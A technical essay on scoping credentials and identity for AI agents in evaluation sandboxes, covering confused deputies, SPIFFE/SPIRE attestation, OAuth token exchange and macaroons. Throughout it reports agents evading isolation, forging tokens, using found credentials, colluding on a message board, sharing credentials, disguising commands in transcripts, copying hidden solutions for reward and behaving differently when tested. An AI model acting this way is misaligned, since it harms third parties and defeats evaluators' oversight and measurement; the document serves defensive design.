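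Programs can also exercise authority without selecting it, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority. The paper compares it to a building without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Files on Unix computers work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a particular credential, and the system grants or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under.

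If the institution in the running example logs the sandbox in as `eval-runner`, every command the agent issues has all of that account's rights. A command that only needs to download a package from `pkg-mirror` can also read `solutions/repair-042`. A small mistake in the command, such as a wrong path, can then do anything the account permits.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Ambient authority is especially dangerous in a program that acts for somebody else. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

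Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called `SYSX`, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called `STAT` in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in `SYSX`.

The same directory held `BILL`, the company's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write in `SYSX` and let it overwrite the billing records.

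The customer had no permission to write to `BILL`, and the compiler had no reason to. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to specify which it was using for a given request. If it had used the customer's authority for the debugging output, as it should have, the system would have refused the request. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

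Hardy preferred capabilities, which are like the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described, except that a capability also identifies the object it opens. The customer gives the compiler a capability for one output file instead of the file's name. The compiler can't use that capability to write to any other file, and a customer without access to `BILL` has no capability for it to give.

A harness can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the institution keeps the key for `eval-runner` out of the sandbox and gives the agent a tool called `save_output`. The agent supplies a path and content, and the harness writes the file as `eval-runner`. The evaluator expects the path to be `outputs/repair-042-7c1e90ab/fix.patch`. If the agent supplies the path of a file in another run's folder, the storage service overwrites that file, because the request is valid and `eval-runner` can write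 anywhere under `outputs/`. A reading tool built the same way would return the reference solution if given its path.

Anthropic tells its external evaluators to keep the model's API keys outside the test environment. This stops the agent from copying the keys, but doesn't limit what it can do with them through the harness. The same is true of a credential broker, a separate service that adds credentials to an agent's requests.

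When the harness makes a request with a credential that belongs to run `repair-042-7c1e90ab`, the storage service refuses any path outside that run's folder, no matter which tool sent the request. The harness could instead check each path itself before it writes. Hardy considered a similar check for the compiler but saw no good way to do it, because customers had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories and `BILL` was not the only sensitive file in `SYSX`. The check is easier in a harness, because each run should use one known folder. But if the limit exists only in one tool's code, the next tool someone adds may lack it.

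### Why isolation is not enough

When a task needs no outside service, a well-sealed sandbox makes limited access for each run unnecessary, because an agent can't misuse a credential for a service it can't reach. The evaluator should issue no credential at all for such a task. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

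OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when workloads could reach and exploit shared services. Its containers had no direct route to the internet, but agents exploited flaws in the shared package repository, Artifactory, to make it fetch outside material for them. Artifactory fits Miller and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy, a program that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately.

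Isolation also fails through ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The company admits that before July it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, responded to the OpenAI incident by recommending several overlapping layers, including isolating agents and limiting their permissions to the minimum their approved tasks require.

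A second layer of protection adds more when it can fail separately from the first. If isolation and permission checks each fail in one run in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together in one run in 10,000. At OpenAI, Artifactory was a possible route to the internet and also issued its own access tokens, so an agent that took control of it could get past both layers. An evaluator should therefore keep the issuer of run credentials separate from any service that agents call for their tasks.

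### What a narrow scope can and cannot prevent

Narrow credentials would not have stopped much of what happened in 2026, and this is a more serious objection to them. Agents forged tokens, used services that required no credential, and found strangers' passwords in public. A scope limits what a service will do in response to one credential. It works only if the request goes to a service that requires a credential, the service checks the scope correctly, and nobody else can sign credentials in the issuer's name.

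The table applies this to run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` and its three permissions.

| What the agent does | Effect of the narrow credential |
|---|---|
| Requests the reference solution | Prevents it, because the storage service refuses |
| Tries to overwrite another run's patch | Prevents it, because the storage service refuses |
| Gives its credential to another run | Limits the harm to this run's permissions, until the credential expires |
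| Leaves signals for other runs through its package downloads | None, because the task needs the downloads |
| Uses a flaw in `pkg-mirror` to create an administrator token | None, unless the flaw requires a permission that the run lacks |
| Calls a service that accepts anonymous requests | None |
| Uses a stranger's password that it found online | None |

Agents have also used unauthenticated services and other people's credentials in incidents other than the Hugging Face attack. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude got into real companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later case from an October 2026 report by Anthropic. Mythos 5 had to identify the location shown in a photograph. It could not click through a government property map as a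 person would, so it found access tokens and used them to query the map's server directly. On another task, it requested a token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the fee charged to visitors.

To stop runs from leaving signals through package downloads, the evaluator has to redesign the service so that one run can't see another's activity. It can't withdraw the download permission, because the task requires it.

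OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in early July and made other repairs to the repository at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawal itself helped.

The objection is not decisive, because evaluators can combine narrow credentials with other defences. A narrow credential also makes some of those defences easier to design. It blocks access to the reference solutions and other runs' files, so the evaluator can concentrate on the remaining routes, such as flaws in `pkg-mirror` and open internet access.

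### How extra access spoils the measurement

If an agent reads `solutions/repair-042`, copies the patch and submits it, the score no longer measures the agent's ability to repair software, even though no data has been lost and every service still works.

OpenAI found a very similar case in its training runs. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent discovered that it could write files into the copy's environment, which gave it access to the program itself. It submitted an exact copy and received a reward. Because this was training, the reward made the model more likely to do the same thing again.

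The July message board could have invalidated a whole evaluation. According to METR, agents worked out within hours how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. Most refrained from submitting these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the flags would have counted as successes.

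Extra access can also make scores too low. Some agents on the board ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. A low score from such a run reflects how the agent spent its time as much as what it could do. If each run can reach only what its task requires, the evaluator has fewer alternative explanations to rule out for a high or low score.

### Realistic tests and imitation accounts

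Narrow access makes a test less realistic. Many people run agents under their own accounts, with access to everything those accounts can open. An evaluator can't learn how an agent behaves with that much access from a test that withholds it. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access in testing against its risks.

An evaluator can often get the realism without the risk by using imitation accounts, which look like an institution's accounts but work only inside the test. For example, the harness could leave a key in the sandbox for an account called `eval-runner-sim`. The key would open a copy of `lab-storage` filled with invented files, along with an imitation `solutions` folder. A separate issuer, which no real service trusts, would sign the key. If the agent used the key, the evaluator would learn something about its behaviour without any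 loss to the institution. The folder could also contain a patch with a distinctive error, which would reappear in the agent's output if it copied the file.

Anthropic built a similar, simplified setup to study the Hugging Face attack. A model could reach the flag only by going through a simulated package manager with administrator credentials, then through a simulated Hugging Face that leaked a service token. None of Anthropic's current production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. A test with imitation credentials could therefore distinguish a model with a known tendency to cheat from the others.

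It is less clear how well such results predict behaviour with real credentials. A model that correctly identifies an account as fake may use it more freely than a real one, which would make the model look worse than it is. A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Anthropic warns of both problems. Imitation accounts are better for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often an agent would misuse a real account.

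The imitation credentials and invented names also have to be fake in every respect. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet, which no one intended. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Before a run starts, the evaluator should try the imitation credentials against real services to confirm that they fail, and check that the invented names don't belong to anyone.

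Some tasks still need a live website, because a copy can't reproduce everything on it. Anthropic reviewed its evaluations with this in mind after the incidents. According to Engadget, the company has stopped running some of the public ones, and has moved others offline or rebuilt them so that their tasks don't reach live sites. When a test of an unreleased model requires the internet, Anthropic will work with outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

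### Telling runs apart and stopping one of them

Under the argument so far, every run of `repair-042` could share one narrow credential. The case for separate credentials depends on what happens when one run misbehaves.

When a service's logs don't include the run's name, investigators have to work backwards from transcripts, which can take a lot of work. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Separate credentials for each run would help with services that the evaluator runs itself, because each log entry could include the run's name. They would not have replaced Anthropic's search, because the evaluator's services keep no record of what an agent does on the open internet.

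Transcripts may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. A log kept by the storage service still gives investigators a second record that doesn't depend on the agent's sandbox.

Sharing a credential also makes it more disruptive to respond to a suspicious run. If 10,000 runs use one credential and one of them starts probing other systems, revoking the credential interrupts the other 9,999. Responders who aren't yet sure anything is wrong have a strong reason to wait. They could stop the suspicious run's sandbox instead, but a copy of the credential the agent had left elsewhere would still work. If each run has its own credential, responders can withdraw one run's access and lose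 only that run's result.

### The cost of separate credentials

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Whether it is practical to issue a credential to each agent at that scale depends largely on where the permissions are stored.

If the server that holds `calendar-lib` keeps a list of everyone who may read it, 30,000 runs require adding and removing 30,000 entries. Miller and colleagues argue that this burden is why systems based on access lists usually assign permissions to broad, stable units such as user accounts. They also argue that least privilege requires separate permissions for each running copy of a program. Even a separate account for each program, such as `eval-runner`, is therefore too coarse.

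The burden mostly disappears when each run carries its own permissions. The server then needs only the issuer's public key to check a signed token, whether there are ten runs or 30,000. If each token takes up one kilobyte, 30,000 of them take up about 30 megabytes. Before Hardy and his colleagues built an operating system around capabilities, they feared that the capabilities would fill most of the storage. Hardy reports that the resulting systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He worked for the company behind the system and was writing about single computers in the 1980s, so his report is encouraging but doesn't prove that a modern evaluation platform would see the same savings.

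Deciding what each credential should permit takes the most work, but an evaluator only has to do it once per task. Every run of the task can reuse the same permissions with a new name and output folder. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, so an evaluator would need at most 898 sets of permissions for any number of runs, and software may be able to draft some of them.

Giving each run its own credentials has other drawbacks. If the issuer stops working, no new run can get credentials. The issuer's signing key also becomes an attractive target for theft. Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities to their older mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both. An institution that issues a credential to every run but leaves the old `eval-runner` key working in its sandboxes would have the same problem, because agents could keep using the old key.

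## Giving a run an identity it cannot choose

Before an issuer gives run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` its own credential, it must verify that the request comes from that run. If it relied on a name supplied by the agent, an agent in any other run could supply the same name. The evaluator therefore assigns each run a run identity, an identifier that services can verify and the agent cannot choose.

### What exactly has an identity

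The word "agent" covers several things that need separate identifiers. When the agent repairing `calendar-lib` downloads a package, a model produces the request, and an agent program (the prompts, tools and control code around the model) carries it out. The program works for a user, here the institution. Its task is `repair-042`, and this attempt at the task is the run `repair-042-7c1e90ab`.

If a user and an agent program share one identifier, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out lending an agent a person's login for this reason. He would always give the agent its own identity. When the agent works for one person, each request would also include that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both it and that person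 are allowed to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agrees that agents need their own identifiers. But NIST's post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company credentials.

Using one identifier for both the model and the agent program causes problems when either changes. Suppose an institution approves `repair-bot` for internet access, then replaces its model with a stronger one and keeps the name. The approval now covers a model nobody assessed. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls this mismatch "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking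 both at every critical operation.

An identifier that covers an agent program and all its runs has the same faults as `eval-runner`. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, avoids the confusion by defining an agent as a single run. Under this definition, a long-lived service starts a new agent whenever it takes on a different task, responds to a different event, or begins the next day's scheduled run. Tasks and runs also need separate identifiers. If a task and its runs all shared the identifier `repair-042`, a retry could open the first attempt's output folder and submit the patch it found there.

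Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. An evaluator needs both kinds. The model and the agent program should keep their identifiers as long as they stay the same, so the evaluator can compare results from different months. Each attempt should get a new run identity, which the evaluator's records should link to the model and program identifiers.

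### Retries, restarts and subagents

| Event | Task identifier | Run identity |
|---|---|---|
| The harness retries `repair-042` after a failure | Same | New |
| The harness starts two attempts at `repair-042` at once | Same | Different for each |
| A container crashes, and the agent continues in a replacement | Same | Same |
| A container crashes, and the agent starts over | Same | New |
| The agent starts a subagent | Same | Same, with a suffix for the subagent |

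Crashes complicate run identity because containers and attempts don't always begin and end together. If services used the container's identifier as the run identity, an agent that continued in a replacement container would lose access to its output folder. If they used the container's name, and the harness gave every container for `repair-042` the same name, a retry would gain access to the first attempt's folder. The harness keeps the transcript, so it can determine whether the agent is continuing or starting over. It should apply one time limit to the whole attempt, or an agent could gain time by crashing its container.

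A subagent is another model session that an agent starts to do part of its work. Surapani and colleagues place subagents on a separate level from the agent that starts them because they found that subagents may have their own memories and credentials. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes giving every agent instance a unique, never reused identity that names the task and the program that created the instance. Silverlock instead treats all the work in a run as one unit with one upper limit on its permissions.

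An evaluator can identify both the run and the subagent in one name, such as `repair-042-7c1e90ab/sub-1`. Services would base their decisions on the run, and their logs would show which subagent made each request. To give a subagent only some of the run's permissions, the credential needs additional information, called delegation claims.

This works only if the harness starts the subagents. If the agent writes a script that calls a model from inside the sandbox, the script's requests will appear under the parent run. That is acceptable for scoring because the run gets a single score. The teams on OpenAI's message board differed in that OpenAI had started each member separately.

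### How a run proves its identity

An agent could copy a password that the harness puts in its sandbox. Workload attestation avoids this by checking the identity of a workload, meaning a running piece of software, from evidence that other systems supply.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE identity consists of a trust domain, which names the organisation or system that issued it, and a path that is unique within that domain (*Workload identity in a hurry*, 2026). The run in the example might have the identity `spiffe://lab.example/run/repair-042-7c1e90ab`.

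SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although no AI is involved.) Based on the sequence in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a run would get its identity as follows:

1. When a machine starts, its helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, the helper sends an identity document that Amazon supplies, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
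2. The server issues an identity to the helper itself.
3. Before the run starts, the harness adds a registration entry to the server. The entry pairs the run's identity with selectors, which are properties that a process must have to receive it. The entry also names the helper as the identity's parent.
4. The helper fetches the entries for its own machine. It creates a private key for the run and asks the server to sign a matching certificate.
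5. A process belonging to the run contacts the helper through a local connection. It doesn't supply a name or a password.
6. The helper gets the process's number from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses the number to look up other properties, such as the user account or the container.
7. The helper compares these properties with the entry and, if they match, gives the certificate and key to the process.

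The certificate is a short-lived identity document. A service checks the server's signature on it and makes the caller prove that it holds the private key. The process never reports which run it belongs to, so it cannot report the wrong one.

The selectors determine which processes receive a run's identity. A process has to match every selector in an entry, according to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, the documentation for a product that isolates containers. If the only selector is a shared user account, any process under that account on the machine will match, including processes from other runs. An agent with administrator rights inside its container may also be able to change some of the properties that selectors check, by switching user accounts or renaming a program. At least one selector should therefore check a property that the harness sets from outside the sandbox.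 Edera offers a random identifier for each isolated zone, which would work if each run had its own zone.

The process in step 5 can be the agent's own code or a program that the harness runs outside the sandbox. Artis has the agent hold the private key that goes with its token, while Silverlock keeps the key in the harness, where the model never receives it. Under either design, an outsider who steals only the token cannot use it. Silverlock's design is safer for evaluations because an agent that holds both the token and the key can give them to another run, and agents on OpenAI's message board shared credentials in this way.

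When one harness process serves many runs, attestation can't distinguish them because the kernel reports the same process each time. The evaluator can solve this by starting a small proxy program for each run, outside the sandbox, and registering each proxy separately.

Attesting a process also doesn't establish which model is generating its requests. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* distinguishes between evidence from the platform, such as a chip's signed report on the software it is running, and claims the agent can't independently verify, such as the names of the model and the user. The article suggests computing a digest of the claims, a short value that changes if they change, and including it in the signed evidence. This prevents later tampering but doesn't make a false claim true. In an evaluation, the harness selects the model and starts the run, so it should supply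 these details.

### Identity tokens for build jobs

Software build services had a similar problem before AI agents became common. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as compiling and testing a program, often on temporary machines. A job with the right permission can request a signed token from GitHub that describes the job, then exchange it with a cloud provider for short-lived credentials, so the project's developers don't need to store a cloud password on GitHub.

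The token contains the repository, the workflow (the file of instructions the job follows), the run number and the attempt number. GitHub fills in these fields, so the job can't choose them. When a developer repeats a workflow run, the run number stays the same and the attempt number goes up by one. An evaluator who adopted this scheme would need both numbers to tell a retry from the first attempt.

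By default, the token's subject, the field that cloud providers usually check, names the repository and either the branch or the deployment environment, but not the run. If a provider's rule checks only the subject, every job on that branch gets the same access. The signed token contains enough other information to tell the runs apart, but the provider's rule has to check it.

GitHub also identifies code less precisely than SPIRE does, by job rather than by process. A job that may request identity tokens receives a temporary secret, and any program in the job that can read the secret can request a token. If the harness and the agent's code ran in the same job, the agent could obtain a token with the same identity as the harness's, so they would need separate jobs.

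### The bootstrap problem

Attestation removes the password from the sandbox, but the SPIRE helper and server still have to authenticate each other. If they used a password, someone would need another credential to deliver it securely, and so on. This is called the bootstrap problem. The SPIFFE book *Solving the bottom turtle* takes its title from the story that the world rests on an endless stack of turtles.

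The evaluator eventually has to accept something without further proof. This could be a cloud provider's statement about a machine or a private key stored in a security chip attached to the machine. Where neither is available, an operator can use a join token, which SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes as a single-use token that the server generates and the operator supplies when starting the helper. A join token is still a secret, but a copy no longer works once the helper has used the token. The operator also gives the helper the server's public certificates in advance so that it can recognise the real server.

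| What the evaluator trusts | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider or security chip | Pass off one machine as another |
| Operator who sets up the helper | Connect the helper to a false server |
| SPIRE server | Issue any run's identity to any process |
| Harness | Register a run's identity for the wrong sandbox |
| Kernel and helper on one machine | Obtain the identity of any run registered to that machine |

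The SPIRE server needs the most protection, because it holds the signing key. A compromised machine does less damage, because the server sends each helper only the entries it is authorised to have. If 30,000 runs are spread evenly over 300 machines, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over its machine can impersonate about 100 runs. With one run per machine, the agent gains no other run's identity. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents, which include single-use infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

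Somebody also has to keep the checking service running. In a comment on Unmitigated Risk's article, Mark Novak warned that issuing very large numbers of separate agent credentials would probably require "six-nines reliability", which is 99.9999% availability, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Evaluators can tolerate far more downtime because they can delay new runs until the service recovers, which may not be an option for a company whose customers depend on its agents.

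### Readable names and random ones

An auditor who finds `repair-042-7c1e90ab` in a log can see which task it belongs to. SPIFFE identities are often readable in the same way. A sample entry from Grey Matter, a maker of networking software, combines a random entry number with an identity that ends in the service's name, `control-api`. *Workload identity in a hurry* gives an example of a machine's identity that includes the cloud provider, the region and the host's name.

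The agent may also be able to read these names. If it opens its own certificate and finds a path containing `run/repair-042`, it has good reason to suspect a test, and Anthropic has warned that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. A neutral name removes only one of many clues, and it works best if the institution uses the same format for agents doing ordinary work.

Readable names are also easier to guess. The agent can infer from its own name that the reference solution might be at `solutions/repair-042`, and that other attempts' names begin with `repair-042-`. If the names ended in consecutive numbers, it could work out the exact names of the attempts just before and after its own.

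Random endings help, but eight characters may be too few. If they are hexadecimal, as in the example, there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible endings. If an evaluator has 30,000 runs of one task, a random guess matches an existing run about once in 143,000 tries. A program can easily make that many guesses if the service doesn't limit requests. The chance that at least two runs share a name is about 1 − e^(−30,000² / (2 × 16⁸)), or 10%. The harness should therefore check for duplicates or use longer endings. With 32 hexadecimal characters, both risks are negligible.

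Guessing a run's name should not give an agent access to anything, since a service is supposed to require the credential as well. But services sometimes accept anonymous requests, as OpenAI's rebuilt repository did, and an agent that knows another run's name may then be able to find that run's files. An unguessable name is a useful second barrier, but no service should treat a name as proof of permission.

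It is probably better to use a random identifier wherever the agent might see it, and to keep a private table that links each identifier to its task, model and agent program. Auditors then have to look up each run, and the evaluator must keep the table for as long as the logs. If the harness holds the certificate and the agent saves its patch to a neutral path inside the sandbox, the agent never sees the run's name, so a readable name does little harm.

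### Where the standards stand in 2026

Organisations already use several of the standards that a run identity needs. SPIRE reached "graduated" status, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's highest maturity level for projects, in August 2022, according to KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*. OAuth 2.0 is well established, as is OpenID Connect, which adds identity information to it. Silverlock also relies on DPoP, a published method for tying an OAuth token to a private key. In September 2026, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

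Standards written with agents in mind are less mature. NIST's August post describes WIMSE, which covers workload identity across several systems, as emerging. AAuth, a proposed protocol that gives each agent instance its own identity, had reached its ninth draft when Silverlock described it as a work in progress.

NIST's project on agent identity began in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and in October NIST published ten design principles based partly on them. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and investigators can trace that identity to whoever launched the agent. The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that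 current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

The OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI identity that published a white paper in October 2025 and answered a NIST request for information in March 2026. In that answer, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. The foundation's AuthZEN specification gives services a common way to check with a separate system whether to allow a request.

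| Standard or document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Established standards |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Open standard and software, both in use |
| DPoP | Published standard |
| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens | Final guidance |
| NIST's ten principles for agent identity | Published guidance, not a technical standard |
| WIMSE | Emerging standard |
| AAuth | Draft |
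| Artis's design | One author's proposal |
| NIST's practice guide on agent identity | Not yet published |

People disagree about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says the larger group favours extensions, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

Evaluators have less reason than most to wait for the unfinished work, because much of it concerns agents that cross between organisations, or that act through a chain of other agents for a person whose consent somebody has to prove. An institution that runs its own harness, issuer, package mirror and storage can place them all in one trust domain and use SPIFFE today. It will still need another way to authenticate to any outside service that doesn't accept its certificates.

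## Tying permissions to one run

A run identity establishes who is calling a service, but not what the caller may do there. The issuer puts the permissions in a token. Suppose run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` is saving its patch to the institution's storage service for outputs, here called `output-store`. The token could contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "run-issuer",
  "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/run/repair-042-7c1e90ab",
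  "aud": "output-store",
  "exp": 1796137200,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "run-output",
      "actions": ["write"],
      "identifier": "outputs/repair-042-7c1e90ab/fix.patch"
    }
  ]
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a common format that combines a list of named fields with the issuer's signature. The expiry is in seconds since the start of 1970 and works out at 3 p.m. UTC on 1 December 2026. Before it accepts the patch, `output-store` has to check the signature and these fields:

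| Part of the token | What it holds | What can happen if the service doesn't check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The issuer's signature over all the fields | An agent can write its own token with any permissions |
| `iss` | The issuer | A token from the wrong issuer works, such as the one for imitation accounts |
| `sub` | The run identity | Another run can use a copy of the token |
| `aud` | The intended service | A token for `pkg-mirror` also works at `output-store` |
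| `actions` | The permitted action | A run that may only write the patch can also delete it |
| `identifier` | The exact resource | The run can overwrite another run's patch |
| `exp` | The expiry | A later run that finds the token can still use it |

The store should verify the signature before relying on the fields, because until then anyone could have written them. It then compares `sub` with the run identity on the caller's certificate. It should compare `identifier` with the file it is about to open, because a storage system may accept several spellings of the same path. It should also require an exact match. If it only checked that a path began with `outputs/repair-042`, any attempt at the task could overwrite the patch from any other attempt.

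### Token exchange

The run starts with an identity document and has to obtain the token above. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, is a standard way to trade one token for another. It comes from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, one of the documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards. In the running example, the exchange would work as follows:

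1. The run's proxy, the small program that represents the run outside the sandbox, sends the issuer a signed token stating the run's identity. This is called the subject token.
2. The proxy names the service where it will use the new token and the permissions it wants.
3. The issuer authenticates the proxy, validates the subject token and consults its policy for the run.
4. The issuer returns a new token, which may permit less than the proxy requested.

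If the issuer skips the authentication in step 3, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

The proxy should request a separate token for each service, because a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service. The run needs to read at the repository server, download at `pkg-mirror` and write at `output-store`. A single token for all three services would allow nine combinations of action and service, but the run needs only three. The extra six include writing to `pkg-mirror`, where the run could leave messages for other runs.

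Jones and colleagues distinguish between impersonation and delegation. If A impersonates B, the service can't tell them apart. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token records that A is acting for B. If the harness exchanged its own login for narrow tokens in the name of `eval-runner`, each token might permit very little, but the store's log would attribute every run's requests to `eval-runner`.

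A token that records delegation names the party whose authority is in use in `sub` and the party making the request in `act`, short for actor. In an evaluation, this is useful for subagents. If `sub-1` starts `sub-2`, and `sub-2` calls the repository server, the token would include:

```
"sub": "spiffe://lab.example/run/repair-042-7c1e90ab",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/run/repair-042-7c1e90ab/sub-2",
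  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/run/repair-042-7c1e90ab/sub-1"
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies an earlier actor. Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, so the inner field is useful only to investigators. If an evaluator wants to refuse `sub-2` because `sub-1` read an untrusted web page, the issuer has to apply that rule before it grants the token. A subject token can also have a `may_act` field, which identifies who may act for the run.

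Token exchange does not guarantee that the new token is weaker than the subject token it was exchanged for. In both worked examples in the standard's appendix, the new token has the same scope as the subject token and expires later, by about 50 minutes in one and 59 in the other. The standard leaves scope and expiry to the issuer, so an evaluator should configure the issuer to refuse any expiry later than the subject token's and any permission outside the task's list.

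Services may also record delegation in different ways. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. An institution that runs all its own services can avoid the problem by choosing one format.

### Detailed authorization requests

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string such as `read`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, argue that such strings are too coarse for a request like read access to one directory and write access to one file. Their standard adds the `authorization_details` list that appears in the example token. Each entry has a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. The standard supplies some common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`, and the designers of a service can add their own. The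 entry for reading the repository needs one for the version:

```
{
  "type": "source-repository",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "calendar-lib",
  "version": "4f2a91c"
}
```

The issuer must refuse any request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognize. If a developer misspells `version`, the run gets no token, so somebody will notice the mistake. If the issuer ignored unknown fields, the same misspelling could get the run a token for every version, including the one with the fix.

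The evaluator should also write separate entries for reading the repository and writing the patch. Every action listed in an entry applies at every location listed there, so a combined entry would let the agent write to the repository too.

When somebody uses this format to ask for part of an existing permission, the issuer has to decide whether the new request is smaller. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare two requests. For example, `write` may include the right to read in one service but not in another. The issuer therefore needs comparison rules for each type of entry.

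### Macaroons

With token exchange, someone has to contact the issuer every time a token needs narrowing. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduces a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and a signature. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that produces a short value from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

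The service that will accept the macaroon chooses a secret root key K and an identifier n. It computes the first signature from these, and each added restriction c produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

and in general sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the latest signature. For example, `output-store` could issue the run a macaroon with these two restrictions:

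- c₁: the path is inside `outputs/repair-042-7c1e90ab/`
- c₂: the time is before 3 p.m.

The holder has s₂ and can use it as the key to add a third restriction, c₃, that the action must be `write`. The resulting macaroon contains s₃ in place of s₂. To check it, the store recomputes the chain from K and n and compares the result with s₃. It then confirms that the request meets all three restrictions.

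Someone who receives only the narrower macaroon can't widen it. Removing c₃ would require s₂, which nobody can work out from s₃. Changing the folder in c₁ would change s₁ and every later signature, and computing those would require s₀. Adding a looser restriction, such as a time before 6 p.m., has no effect because the earlier limit still applies. The store rejects a request if it doesn't recognize one of the restrictions, because it must confirm that every restriction is true.

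However, narrowing affects only the new copy, so an agent that gives a subagent the macaroon with s₃ can keep the one with s₂. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it unless a restriction prevents that. In Birgisson and colleagues' design, a restriction can require fresh proof from another service, so the store could require a recent statement from the harness that the run is still active.

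A more serious drawback is that only a service with the root key can check a macaroon. If the institution gave the same root key to `pkg-mirror` and `output-store`, an agent that took control of the mirror could create macaroons for the store. Each service therefore needs its own key. Biscuits, a related kind of token, use public-key signatures, so any service can check them without being able to create them. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing permissions between agents, uses macaroons anyway because Biscuits are larger and slower to process.

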